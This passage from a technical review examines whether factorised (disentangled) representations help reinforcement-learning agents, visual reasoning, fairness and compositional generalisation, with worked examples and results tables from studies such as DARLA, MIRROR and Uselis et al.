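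Ten students also named the coordinates of three of these models. On average, only 20% could name any coordinate of the autoencoder, while all of them could name at least one coordinate of each of the other two models. They agreed most on the name of the coordinate trained on labels, which they called "number", "digit" or "class". Names for other coordinates varied more, and suggestions for one coordinate of the same model included "left", "thick" and "paint black".

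Later studies tested concepts that networks learn from photographs. In *InfoDisent* (2024), 60 participants per data set saw an image with explanations for the model's two leading answers. They did better than chance at understanding the model's decisions, which is a low standard. In the more demanding task of *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw pictures illustrating one learned part of an object and had to find the matching region among four in a new image. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, and 60% and 52% of the time with two competing methods. Guessing would give at most 25%.

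*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes a study in which 432 participants judged 1,059 dimensions selected from 162 vision models. They judged whether each dimension reflected a kind of thing, a visual property, both or neither. People agreed more readily that a dimension had no clear meaning than on what sort of meaning it had. The median reliability of the majority judgement was 0.77 for dimensions judged to reflect neither, 0.49 for visual properties, 0.43 for kinds of thing and 0.35 for both.

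## Do factorised representations help agents to act?

A robot can use a code whose coordinates nobody can name. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from s onward.

If a robot has to reach for a cube and the cube's colour has its own coordinate, the policy can ignore that coordinate, and repainting the cube will make no difference. Actions can also become simple operations on the code, such as the 36-degree rotation that represents a step right on the wrapped grid, so the agent needs few examples to predict their effects. What the agent learns in one state can also carry over to the symmetric copies of that state. If a transformation g preserves the rewards and the effects of actions,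 there is a best policy for which

V(gs) = V(s)  and  policy(gs) = g policy(s).

For example, if we rotate a grid by 90 degrees along with the agent and its goal, the goal is still the same number of steps away, but the best move changes from "right" to "up".

### A goal on a wrapped grid

Suppose an agent on the wrapped 10-by-10 grid has to reach a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. The agent and the goal can each be in 100 positions, so a table with a value for every pair of positions has 10,000 entries. Shifting the agent and the goal together does not change the number of steps between them. The value therefore depends only on the displacement from one to the other, and there are 100 displacements.

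Treating the axes separately shrinks the table further. The number of steps is the column distance plus the row distance, so the agent can store 20 numbers, 10 for the column displacements and 10 for the row displacements. If the goal is 3 columns to the right and 8 rows up, the agent needs 3 steps right and 2 steps down, because the grid wraps round, so the value is −5.

The reduction from 10,000 to 100 comes from symmetry alone. A code that mixed the column and row displacements would give the same reduction, since it would also have 100 values. Only the reduction from 100 to 20 requires separate coordinates, and it also requires the number of steps to be the sum of the column and row distances. This would not hold if the agent could move diagonally, because the number of steps would then be the larger of the two distances.

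An experiment can therefore show a benefit from equivariance without showing one from factorisation. Training the encoder on extra images may also help, whatever form the code takes. (The inverse-model test of Forward-VAE and the estimation of joint angles from images do not settle the matter, because neither involves choosing actions to earn a reward.)

### New rooms and new colours

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, tested whether a factorised code helps a policy cope with changed surroundings. Their agent learns to see before it learns to act:

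1. A β-VAE learns a code from images, without any rewards.
2. The researchers freeze the encoder, and the agent learns a policy from the codes.
3. They test the policy in changed surroundings without further training.

In a 3D game, the agent earned a point for each can or balloon it collected and lost one for each hat or cake. While it was learning to act, cans and hats appeared only in a green room, and it was then tested with them in a pink room. The encoder had been trained on every object in both rooms, so the test measured whether the policy still worked when the combination of object and room was new to it. In a second task, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for an object and was then tested with new camera angles and object colours. A third test transferred the policy from the simulated arm to a real one.

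The median improvement over ordinary agents was 270%. (The paper also calls this a "2.7 times improvement", so it is unclear whether scores rose to 2.7 or 3.7 times the baseline.) But the ordinary agents had no pretrained encoder, so this figure includes any benefit of pretraining. A better comparison is with an agent whose encoder had the same design and training images but a lower β, which left the factors mixed. The agent with the factorised code transferred significantly better than this one. Across encoders trained with different values of β, performance in the pink room had a correlation of 0.6 with a factorisation score.

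This comparison rules out pretraining as the explanation, but β also controls how much information the code contains. For the robot arm, the factorised encoder used 8 of its 32 coordinates, while the mixed one used all 32. Discarding details could itself help transfer, because it leaves the policy fewer irrelevant details to depend on, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from that of factorisation. Higgins and colleagues, however, find the result more surprising because the factorised encoder used fewer coordinates. Discarding information can also remove details the agent needs. In the 3D game, an ordinary β-VAE with a penalty strong enough to separate the factors lost the objects, so the researchers had to train it to reconstruct another network's features instead of pixels.

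Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, ran a much larger study, using the robot finger and cube from Dittadi and colleagues' data set. They trained 240 encoders, half β-VAEs and half Ada-GVAEs, and 11,520 policies for reaching the cube or pushing it to a target. The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained on only four of those. The tests used the four colours that only the encoders had been trained on, colours that were new to both, a sphere instead of the cube, and the real robot.

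Many policies transferred well. All the reaching policies tested on a sphere in the practised colours came within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers also tested 50 promising policies on the real robot with green and blue cubes, and about 80% of them came within 5 cm.

Factorisation explained little of this success. In the reaching task, some factorisation scores correlated weakly with performance on colours the encoder was trained on, but not with performance on colours new to it. The weak correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how accurately a small network could predict the true factors from the code.

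Adjusting for prediction accuracy may be too strict. If separating the factors makes them easier to predict, the adjustment removes part of the benefit of factorisation. But the correlation was weak even before the adjustment. The task may also have left little room for improvement, because the policies received the joint angles directly and needed the code mainly to locate the object.

An ordinary policy network also isn't designed to exploit separate coordinates, so Träuble and colleagues repeated all the policy training with a penalty for using many coordinates. Transfer improved, but it still had no clear link with factorisation. The best guide to transfer was the small network's accuracy at predicting the factors in images with a similar change. Measuring this accuracy takes only a few labelled images.

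### Colours that mislead

A policy can fail when an irrelevant property is correlated with a relevant one during training. Suppose that an object's size matters for the task and its colour does not, but large objects are usually red. A method that forces coordinates to be independent tends to mix size and colour. The coordinate that the policy uses for size then changes when a large object is blue instead of red.

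Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace independence with conditional independence. Once we know a coordinate's previous value and the agent's last action, the other coordinates should add no information about its current value. An object's colour a moment ago already determines its colour now, so its size adds nothing, however strongly the two are correlated. Their method, CMID, adds the following steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

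1. For each coordinate, find moments in the training data with a similar previous value and a similar last action.
2. Exchange all the other coordinates between these moments, which breaks any dependence that the previous value and the action do not explain.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the altered codes from real ones, and train the encoder to make them indistinguishable.

In theory, the condition should cover the whole history of the coordinate and the actions. But Dunion and colleagues use only the latest step, and the agent learned faster this way than with longer histories.

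They tested CMID on simulated control tasks in which an object's colour was correlated with properties such as joint positions. When the correlation changed, agents that combined CMID with the learning algorithm SVEA earned on average 77% more reward than agents that used SVEA alone. Both groups of agents learned their encoders while learning to act, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. CMID also generalised better than TED, the group's earlier method, which assumes that factors are independent.

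However, a code that mixes factors can also meet the condition. If a joint moves by exactly the commanded amount and the colour stays constant, a coordinate that stores the joint angle plus the colour is fully predictable from its previous value and the action. The 77% gain shows that the training method works, but it is only indirect evidence that factorisation is the reason for the gain.

### Symmetry in the network or in the code

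A policy network can use symmetry by being equivariant, which means that policy(gs) = g policy(s) for a symmetry g and state s. For example, tying some of the network's weights together ensures that rotating the input rotates the chosen action. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2025) reports that such networks, including those of van der Pol and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, can learn from less data but take more computation. Nothing in these networks requires a separate coordinate for each factor, so the gain comes from equivariance rather than factorisation.

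Delliaux and colleagues put the symmetry into the code instead. Their world model consists of an encoder, a transition model that predicts how each action changes the code, and a model that predicts the reward. On a wrapped grid, the code has one angle for the column and one for the row. The predicted next code is

ẑ′ = z ⊕ Δ(z, a),

where Δ is the learned effect of action a, and ⊕ adds angles and returns to 0 after a full turn. The designers have to know that the world is cyclic, but not how many steps make a cycle. On a ring of seven cells, the model learned by itself that each step is a seventh of a turn.

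As in Forward-VAE, the designers also specify which coordinates each action can change. Properties without a known symmetry get ordinary coordinates. In a first-person 3D game, for example, the code has one angle for the direction the player faces and two ordinary coordinates for position in the room.

To test the model, Delliaux and colleagues checked how often the true next state was the best match for the prediction, using transitions absent from training:

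| World | Group-structured code | Same size, no built-in structure | Rotation matrices of Quessard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped 5 × 5 grid | 96% | 56% | 100% |
| Grid with edges, where the agent turns and moves forward | 86% | 13% | 83% |
| First-person 3D game | 81% | 59% | 18% |

The results for the grids come from very small tests. The wrapped grid has only 50 possible transitions, so holding out 10% leaves five for testing. The 3D game, with 20,000 test transitions, gives stronger evidence. The rotation matrices do badly there, probably because they treat every part of the code as cyclic, although the player's position is not.

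Delliaux and colleagues then trained three agents to reach a goal, all on the same recorded data. One used ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The other two also had a world model, one with the built-in structure and one without. For every recorded state, the world model predicted the result of every possible action, and the agent learned from these predictions as well as from the real data. The agent with the structured model learned better.

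Comparing the two agents with world models shows that the benefit does not come merely from having a world model. But the structured model differs from the other both in using angles, which build in the symmetry, and in restricting what each action can change, which builds in the factorisation. Delliaux and colleagues did not test either feature alone, so how much factorisation contributes is unknown.

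### Learning how a rotation changes an image

Equivariant policies are harder to build when the camera views the scene at an angle. If someone turns a drawer on a table, its picture changes in a way that no rotation of the picture can reproduce. The direction in which the robot has to pull changes too. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, note that earlier methods avoid the problem by converting the images, for example into a height map seen from directly above. Their own method has to know the symmetry group, here the rotations in the plane of the table, but it learns from recorded data how these rotations change images and robot commands:

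1. An autoencoder compresses the images.
2. A second encoder turns each compressed image into 16 pairs of numbers that rotate and 32 numbers that stay fixed. A similar encoder handles the commands.
3. To apply a rotation, the program rotates the pairs and decodes the results into a new image and a new command.
4. A discriminator learns to distinguish transformed records from real ones, while the encoders and decoders learn to make them indistinguishable. Each record contains an image, a command, the next image and the reward, which stays the same.
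5. Penalties encourage the transformations to combine as rotations do.

The policy starts from a network f that imitates recorded actions. For an image o, it computes

policy(o) = (1/n) Σ g⁻¹ f(g o),

where g runs over n equally spaced rotations. In other words, it transforms the image, computes a command, turns the command back, and averages the results. With 16 rotations, the success rates on four simulated tasks were:

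| Policy | Opening a drawer | Closing a drawer | Dropping a cube | Lifting a hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 71% | 88% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| MIRROR | 72% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Hand-designed transformation | 65% | 86% | 81% | 85% | 79% |
| LaLiGAN | 65% | 74% | 85% | 61% | 71% |
| SymGAN | 66% | 86% | 82% | 50% | 71% |

Liu and colleagues adapted SymGAN and LaLiGAN, two earlier methods for learning symmetries, to these tasks. The three methods compared with MIRROR also averaged 16 commands, which might smooth out errors, but they had lower success rates than plain imitation overall. MIRROR's advantage therefore depends on its transformations. This is evidence that equivariance helps, but it doesn't show that factorisation does, because the code separates what rotates from what does not without having to give the drawer's position and angle separate coordinates.

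Liu and colleagues also trained policies in simulation on height maps and outlines of the target object, then ran them on a real arm without further training. In 20 attempts at each task, the arm opened the drawer 13 times, closed it 19 times, dropped the cube correctly 9 times and lifted the hammer 16 times. The policies can therefore transfer to a real arm, but these counts don't measure how much the symmetry contributed.

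### Wrong and partial symmetries

A symmetry that does not quite hold can make a policy worse. Suppose a short wall separates two neighbouring cells of the wrapped grid, and the goal is immediately to the right of the agent. In 99 of the agent's 100 possible positions, the best move is "right". In the remaining position, the wall blocks that move, and the shortest route takes three steps: up, right and down. A policy that depends only on the displacement will push against the wall forever, whereas an ordinary table with 10,000 entries could store the exception.

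The robot experiments provide evidence of such harm. SymGAN's transformations lowered the success rate for lifting the hammer from 82% to 50%. On a measure of how badly successive rotations combine, SymGAN's average error was 1.99 and LaLiGAN's was 1.84, compared with 0.72 for MIRROR. The evidence against the hand-designed transformation is weaker, because its average success rate is about one percentage point below that of plain imitation, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

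MIRROR's transformations are also imperfect but still help, so a symmetry does not have to be exact to be useful. Learning the transformations from data reduces the risk of using a wrong one, but the data must show the symmetry. Liu and colleagues warn that if the drawer always faces the same way in the recordings, the learned transformations may change nothing.

Another response is to apply the symmetry only where it holds, as Delliaux and colleagues do when they give the player's position ordinary coordinates. This does not help with the wall, which breaks the symmetry in only one place. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) uses a groupoid for such cases. Like a group, a groupoid consists of reversible transformations, but each one applies only between particular states, so two can be combined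 only if the second starts where the first ends. A groupoid can therefore relate two similar street corners without implying that the whole city looks the same after a rotation.

The agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around, with obstacles and terrain that carries a penalty, and sees only the 3 × 3 window of cells around it. If two windows match after a rotation or reflection, the agent treats them as the same type and stores one set of action values for both. When it uses these values, it rotates or reflects the actions to match the current window. On a crowded grid of 200 by 200 cells, the agent found about 1,350 types, so each type covered about 30 of the 40,000 cells on average.

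On a crowded 50 × 50 grid, the agent learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first but soon overtook it. On sparse grids it generalised too much, because most windows were empty. Two empty windows can be at different distances from the goal, and the best move from one may be wrong for the other. Matching windows do not guarantee that V(gs) = V(s), which would require the match to hold all along the route to the goal. On crowded grids, each type of window covers fewer cells, and the window shows nearby obstacles that the agent should avoid wherever it is.

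Opperman and colleagues compare their agent only with ordinary Q-learning, which shares no values between cells. The results suggest that sharing helps on crowded grids, but they are not evidence that a groupoid is needed. A simpler agent might do as well by sharing values only between identical windows, without rotations or reflections. The experiment also does not test factorisation, because the agent stores its values by type of window and does not learn a code with separate factors.

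## Do they help with reasoning and unfamiliar combinations?

A robot policy can often succeed by locating one object, even if its representation mixes all the other factors together, whereas a reasoning puzzle can make every factor matter. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) built such puzzles in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, modelling them on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test.

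### The puzzles

Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last picture missing, and the solver chooses the missing one from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row. For example, the objects might be red throughout the first row, green throughout the second, and blue in the first two pictures of the third. If only colour is constant in the first two rows, the answer is the candidate with a blue object. The solver must work out which factors stay constant, and only the correct candidate keeps them all constant in the third row.

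Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders without labels on slightly modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, using the β-VAE and its relatives. They then trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each encoder, 3,600 in all. Each network compares the pictures' codes two at a time, adds up the results, and gives each candidate a score.

During the first 20,000 training steps, more factorised codes tended to give better accuracy. Accuracy correlated most strongly with two scores that test how a code responds when one factor is fixed and the others vary. It correlated slightly less with DCI disentanglement and only weakly with MIG. By 100,000 steps, the strong correlations had disappeared, and the encoder's reconstruction error was a better guide to accuracy. With enough examples, a network can apparently learn to use a mixed code. Even the early stage involved many examples,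 since each step used 32 new puzzles and the first 20,000 steps therefore used 640,000.

Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with codes from Ada-GVAE, which learns from unannotated pairs. Codes with lower reconstruction error on the pairs tended to give better reasoning, again only when there were few puzzles. Both studies report correlations across models, so either factorisation or some other property of the better codes could explain the better reasoning.

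### Biased training data and fairness

Locatello and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on biased data. A classifier might learn to recognise shapes from images of red objects only, and then have to recognise them in objects of every other colour.

A perfectly factorised code protects a decision tree from this bias, because the colour coordinate never varies in the training data and so the tree never uses it. A predictor that uses a mixed code can still have the bias. Suppose the code rotates size (z₁) and colour (z₂) by 45 degrees, with u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and every training image has average colour, so z₂ = 0. A predictor of size can then learn the rule "size = √2 · u₁", which is right for every training image. If a new shape has average size but its colour is one standard deviation above average, u₁ is 0.71 and the rule gives a size of 1 instead of 0.

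Locatello and colleagues trained boosted decision trees with 10,000 labelled examples on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, repeating the training ten times for each target factor with different random biases. Across Ada-GVAE models, codes with higher factorisation scores tended to give better accuracy on the shifted test data, as did codes with a lower reconstruction error on pairs. These are again correlations. The shift generally reduced accuracy, but the results were still much better than guessing from class frequencies.

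Only the classifier's training data were biased. The encoder had learned from pairs that included all the colours, so this test does not show how an encoder handles combinations that are new to it.

The fairness test used demographic parity, which requires a classifier's predictions to have the same distribution for every value of a sensitive property. Unfairness correlated as strongly with the reconstruction error on pairs as with the factorisation scores. Locatello and colleagues also found that Ada-GVAE models trained on pairs that differed in one factor, and chosen by this error, gave fairer classifiers than unsupervised models chosen using labels. But the "sensitive" properties were factors in the standard image collections, such as an object's colour, not attributes of people.

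### Is it the separation or the information?

A code may help with puzzles because it separates the factors, or because it contains more accurate information about them. Nai, Wen and colleagues, in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, compared these explanations using 720 encoders and 7,200 reasoning networks. Half of the encoders were VAEs of the kind in the 2019 study. The other half used BYOL, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image and does nothing to separate the factors. Half of the reasoning networks had the earlier design, called WReN, and the others were transformers. The best codes of each kind gave these accuracies:

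| Data set | Reasoning network | VAE codes | BYOL codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | WReN | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Shapes3D | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Modified dSprites | WReN | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Modified dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% |

BYOL did at least as well as the VAEs in every case, although its codes were much less factorised. The best BYOL codes for Shapes3D scored 0.12 to 0.13 on a factorisation measure suited to codes of different lengths, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the VAEs. BYOL also learned about as quickly on Shapes3D, so learning from few examples did not require a factorised code.

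Nai and colleagues measured the information in a code by how accurately a linear classifier could predict the factors from it. For VAE codes and WReN on Shapes3D, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91 with success at the puzzles after 5,000 steps. Among the factorisation scores, the highest correlation was 0.62, while DCI disentanglement had 0.19 and MIG 0.04. For BYOL codes, linear predictability had a correlation of 0.77 with success, and the factorisation scores all had negative correlations. According to Nai and colleagues, the 2019 study had underestimated linear predictability and so made factorisation look more important than it was.

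They then asked whether factorisation still helped among codes whose factors were about equally predictable. They subtracted from each VAE code's factorisation score the average score of the five codes closest to it in predictability. The adjusted scores' correlations with WReN's accuracy were between 0.09 and 0.28 after 1,000 steps, and between −0.10 and 0.10 after 10,000. This leaves at most a small benefit early in training, though the adjustment may be too strict, like the similar one for robot policies.

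Factors can be predicted linearly even when they don't have separate coordinates, because a linear predictor can undo a rotation, as can the first layer of a reasoning network. This may be why the choice of coordinates mattered so little.

The puzzles can also help the encoder, because a row in which colour stays constant is a set of images matched on colour. *DAReN* (2021) uses such rules as weak supervision and reports that learning factorisation and reasoning together improves both. The result does not show that the better factorisation caused the better reasoning, because both improved at once.

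### Why a new combination can defeat a factorised code

Suppose an encoder trains only on red squares and blue circles. Colour and shape always change together, so the training images do not determine what code a blue square should get. Adding red circles makes it possible to separate colour from shape, but still does not determine the code of a blue square.

Let c be 1 for blue and 0 for red, and let s be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. If the decoder g(c, s) draws red circles, red squares and blue circles correctly, so does

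g(c, s) + c · s · h,

where h is any picture at all, because c · s is 0 for all three. The two decoders differ only on the blue square. Similarly, two encoders can agree on every training image and still disagree on the blue square, with one giving it the code (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), which is the code of a blue circle. On the training images, both have a perfectly factorised code. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, accordingly warn that guarantees of identifiability hold only for the training distribution.

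More images of the same three combinations would not help, but an assumption about how the factors combine can. An additive decoder, for example, has no term in c · s, so

g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) − g(0, 0).

The picture of the blue square must then be the blue circle plus the red square minus the red circle. If the circle fits inside the square, the pixels inside the circle are blue + red − red, which is blue, and the corners are black + red − black, which is red. The assumption therefore wrongly predicts a blue disc on a red square. A decoder that multiplies an outline by a colour would produce a blue square, because it could learn the outline from the red square and the colour from the blue circle.

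One can restrict the encoder instead. If it computes the shape coordinate from the outline alone, it must give a blue square the same value as a red one. Either way, the assumption has to match how the factors interact. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes interacting factors as the hard case, in which highly factorised models can still fail on new combinations.

### Tests on left-out combinations and values

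In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained models on dSprites and Shapes3D with some combinations or values of the factors removed, then checked how well the models reconstructed the missing images. The more factorised models did no better than the others, and the researchers concluded that factorised codes were not sufficient for the harder kinds of generalisation.

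Tonnaer, one of the developers of LSBD-VAE, ran a similar test in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*. LSBD-VAE, which uses known symmetries, had some advantage on left-out images of the moving square, but not on the other data sets. Success on dSprites and Shapes3D again depended more on how much was missing from the training data than on how factorised the code was.

A bad reconstruction can have two causes, as Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lost in Latent Space*. The encoder may give the new combination the wrong code, or the decoder may be unable to draw a correct code that it has never received. Schott and colleagues examined encoders by asking models to predict the factors from images. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and CelebGlow, a collection of generated faces. About 30% of the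 images were for training and the rest for testing. Besides a random division, they used three harder ones:

- **Composition.** Certain combinations are missing, although each value occurs in training. For instance, there might be large objects and objects on the right, but no large objects on the right.
- **Interpolation.** Some values in the middle of a factor's range are missing, such as every other size.
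- **Extrapolation.** All values above a limit are missing, so the test might contain larger objects than any in training.

No approach succeeded at all three. Performance fell most on MPI3D, the photographs of a real robot arm. On Shapes3D, many models handled composition and interpolation well. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, walls and object stay in roughly the same places, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot. Composition and interpolation also lowered scores only slightly on CelebGlow.

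When an object was larger than any in training, models tended to predict a size closer to the training average. But if only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the predictions for the others usually stayed accurate. Schott and colleagues call this behaviour modular, and it appeared even in networks not trained to produce a factorised code.

Four of the 17 approaches were designed to learn factorised codes: the β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL, a method that learns from time order. Schott and colleagues trained each encoder, froze it, then trained a small network with labels to predict the factors from its code. On the harder tests, these models did worse overall than networks trained directly on labels. Among the four approaches, DCI disentanglement correlated with performance at 0.63, though this varied between data sets and tests. Schott and colleagues computed the DCI score on the codes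 of both training and test images, so a high score may partly reflect how well the encoder handled the unfamiliar images.

The small network predicted almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99) when given a code that was perfectly factorised on the test images as well. The difficulty therefore lay in obtaining a code that stays factorised on unfamiliar images, which a code learned from familiar images may not do.

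A later model can easily read individual factors off a perfect code, but it may fail at harder tasks, and keeping the factors separate can help. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) reports an experiment in which the inputs were already fully factorised. Models had to match them to descriptions, and six combinations, including "red metal ball", were missing from training. A method that treats each factor separately generalised better to missing combinations than a small network modelled on CLIP, which received the same inputs but could mix the factors.

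### Codes in which concepts add up

The additive rule gave the wrong pixels for the blue square, but it can still hold for the square's code, because a nonlinear encoder can turn a complicated interaction into a sum. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) calls a code "abstract" if it represents every factor linearly, and notes that a linear classifier trained on such a code can readily generalise to unseen stimuli.

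Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked when such an extension must work. They consider a fixed encoder and linear classifiers, one for each concept, trained on only some of the combinations. The classifiers have to be right about every combination, and their confidence must not depend on which permitted set of combinations they trained on. For concepts with two values each, Uselis and colleagues prove that the code must then have two properties:

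1. **Linearity.** The code of a combination is a sum with one vector for each concept, such as z(blue, square) = u(blue) + v(square).
2. **Right angles.** The direction from red to blue is perpendicular to the direction from circle to square.

Conversely, a code with both properties generalises in this sense. The proof covers training sets that contain any selection of just over half of the combinations. It also covers training sets that contain a single reference combination and, for each concept, one combination that differs from it only in that concept.

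A small example shows why the angle matters. If the red circle is at (0, 0), the red square at (1, 0) and the blue circle at (0, 1), then the blue square lies at (1, 1). Training a linear classifier in the usual way eventually gives the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. For colour, this is the horizontal line at height 0.5, which puts the blue square on the correct side. Moving the blue circle to (−1, 0.5) moves the blue square to (0, 0.5). The widest-margin boundary is then the perpendicular bisector of the line between the red and blue circles, which puts the blue square on the red side. A horizontal line at height 0.25 would classify all four correctly, but training does not produce it.

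The directions do not have to line up with coordinates, since rotating the whole code preserves both sums and right angles. This fits Nai and colleagues' finding that solving the puzzles does not require one coordinate per factor. The theorem still requires the concepts to have separate directions.

With the right structure, training on a few combinations can be enough to handle unfamiliar ones. Uselis and colleagues cite a framework by Mahajan and colleagues in which k concepts, each with n values, require only 1 + k(n − 1) combinations. For three concepts with ten values each, that is 28 of the 1,000 possible combinations.

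### Large pretrained models

Models trained on web images have seen far more combinations than any encoder trained on dSprites, but still only a small fraction of those possible. For example, photographs of a person on a cat are much rarer than photographs of a cat on a person. Uselis and colleagues note that such models often fail on unusual combinations of familiar concepts. They measured how closely the theory fits CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone.

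On dSprites, MPI3D and a set of rendered animals, a sum of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the pretrained models' code, compared with 12% to 42% for the random baseline. Directions for different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network and about 0.54 for directions within the same concept. Pretrained models therefore have part of the required structure, although nobody trained them to factorise these concepts.

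Uselis and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Models whose codes were closer to a sum were consistently more accurate on the new combinations, and an untrained network did worst on both measures. The pattern held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations.

This is the best evidence so far that a kind of factorisation is associated with generalisation in large models, but it is again a correlation across models, and better training could improve both the structure and the accuracy. Uselis and colleagues also estimated the vectors from the whole data set, so the measure of structure already reflects how the encoder treats the test combinations. Those combinations were new to the classifiers, but the experiment did not control whether the encoders had seen them in pretraining. The theorem also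 takes the encoder as given, so it does not explain how to train one that handles unfamiliar images.

New combinations of features are also only part of the problem. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), which likewise disputes that factorised codes are enough, distinguishes new combinations of features, such as a blue square, from new combinations of objects in a scene. It describes the performance of several existing methods on scenes with unfamiliar sets of objects as relatively understudied.
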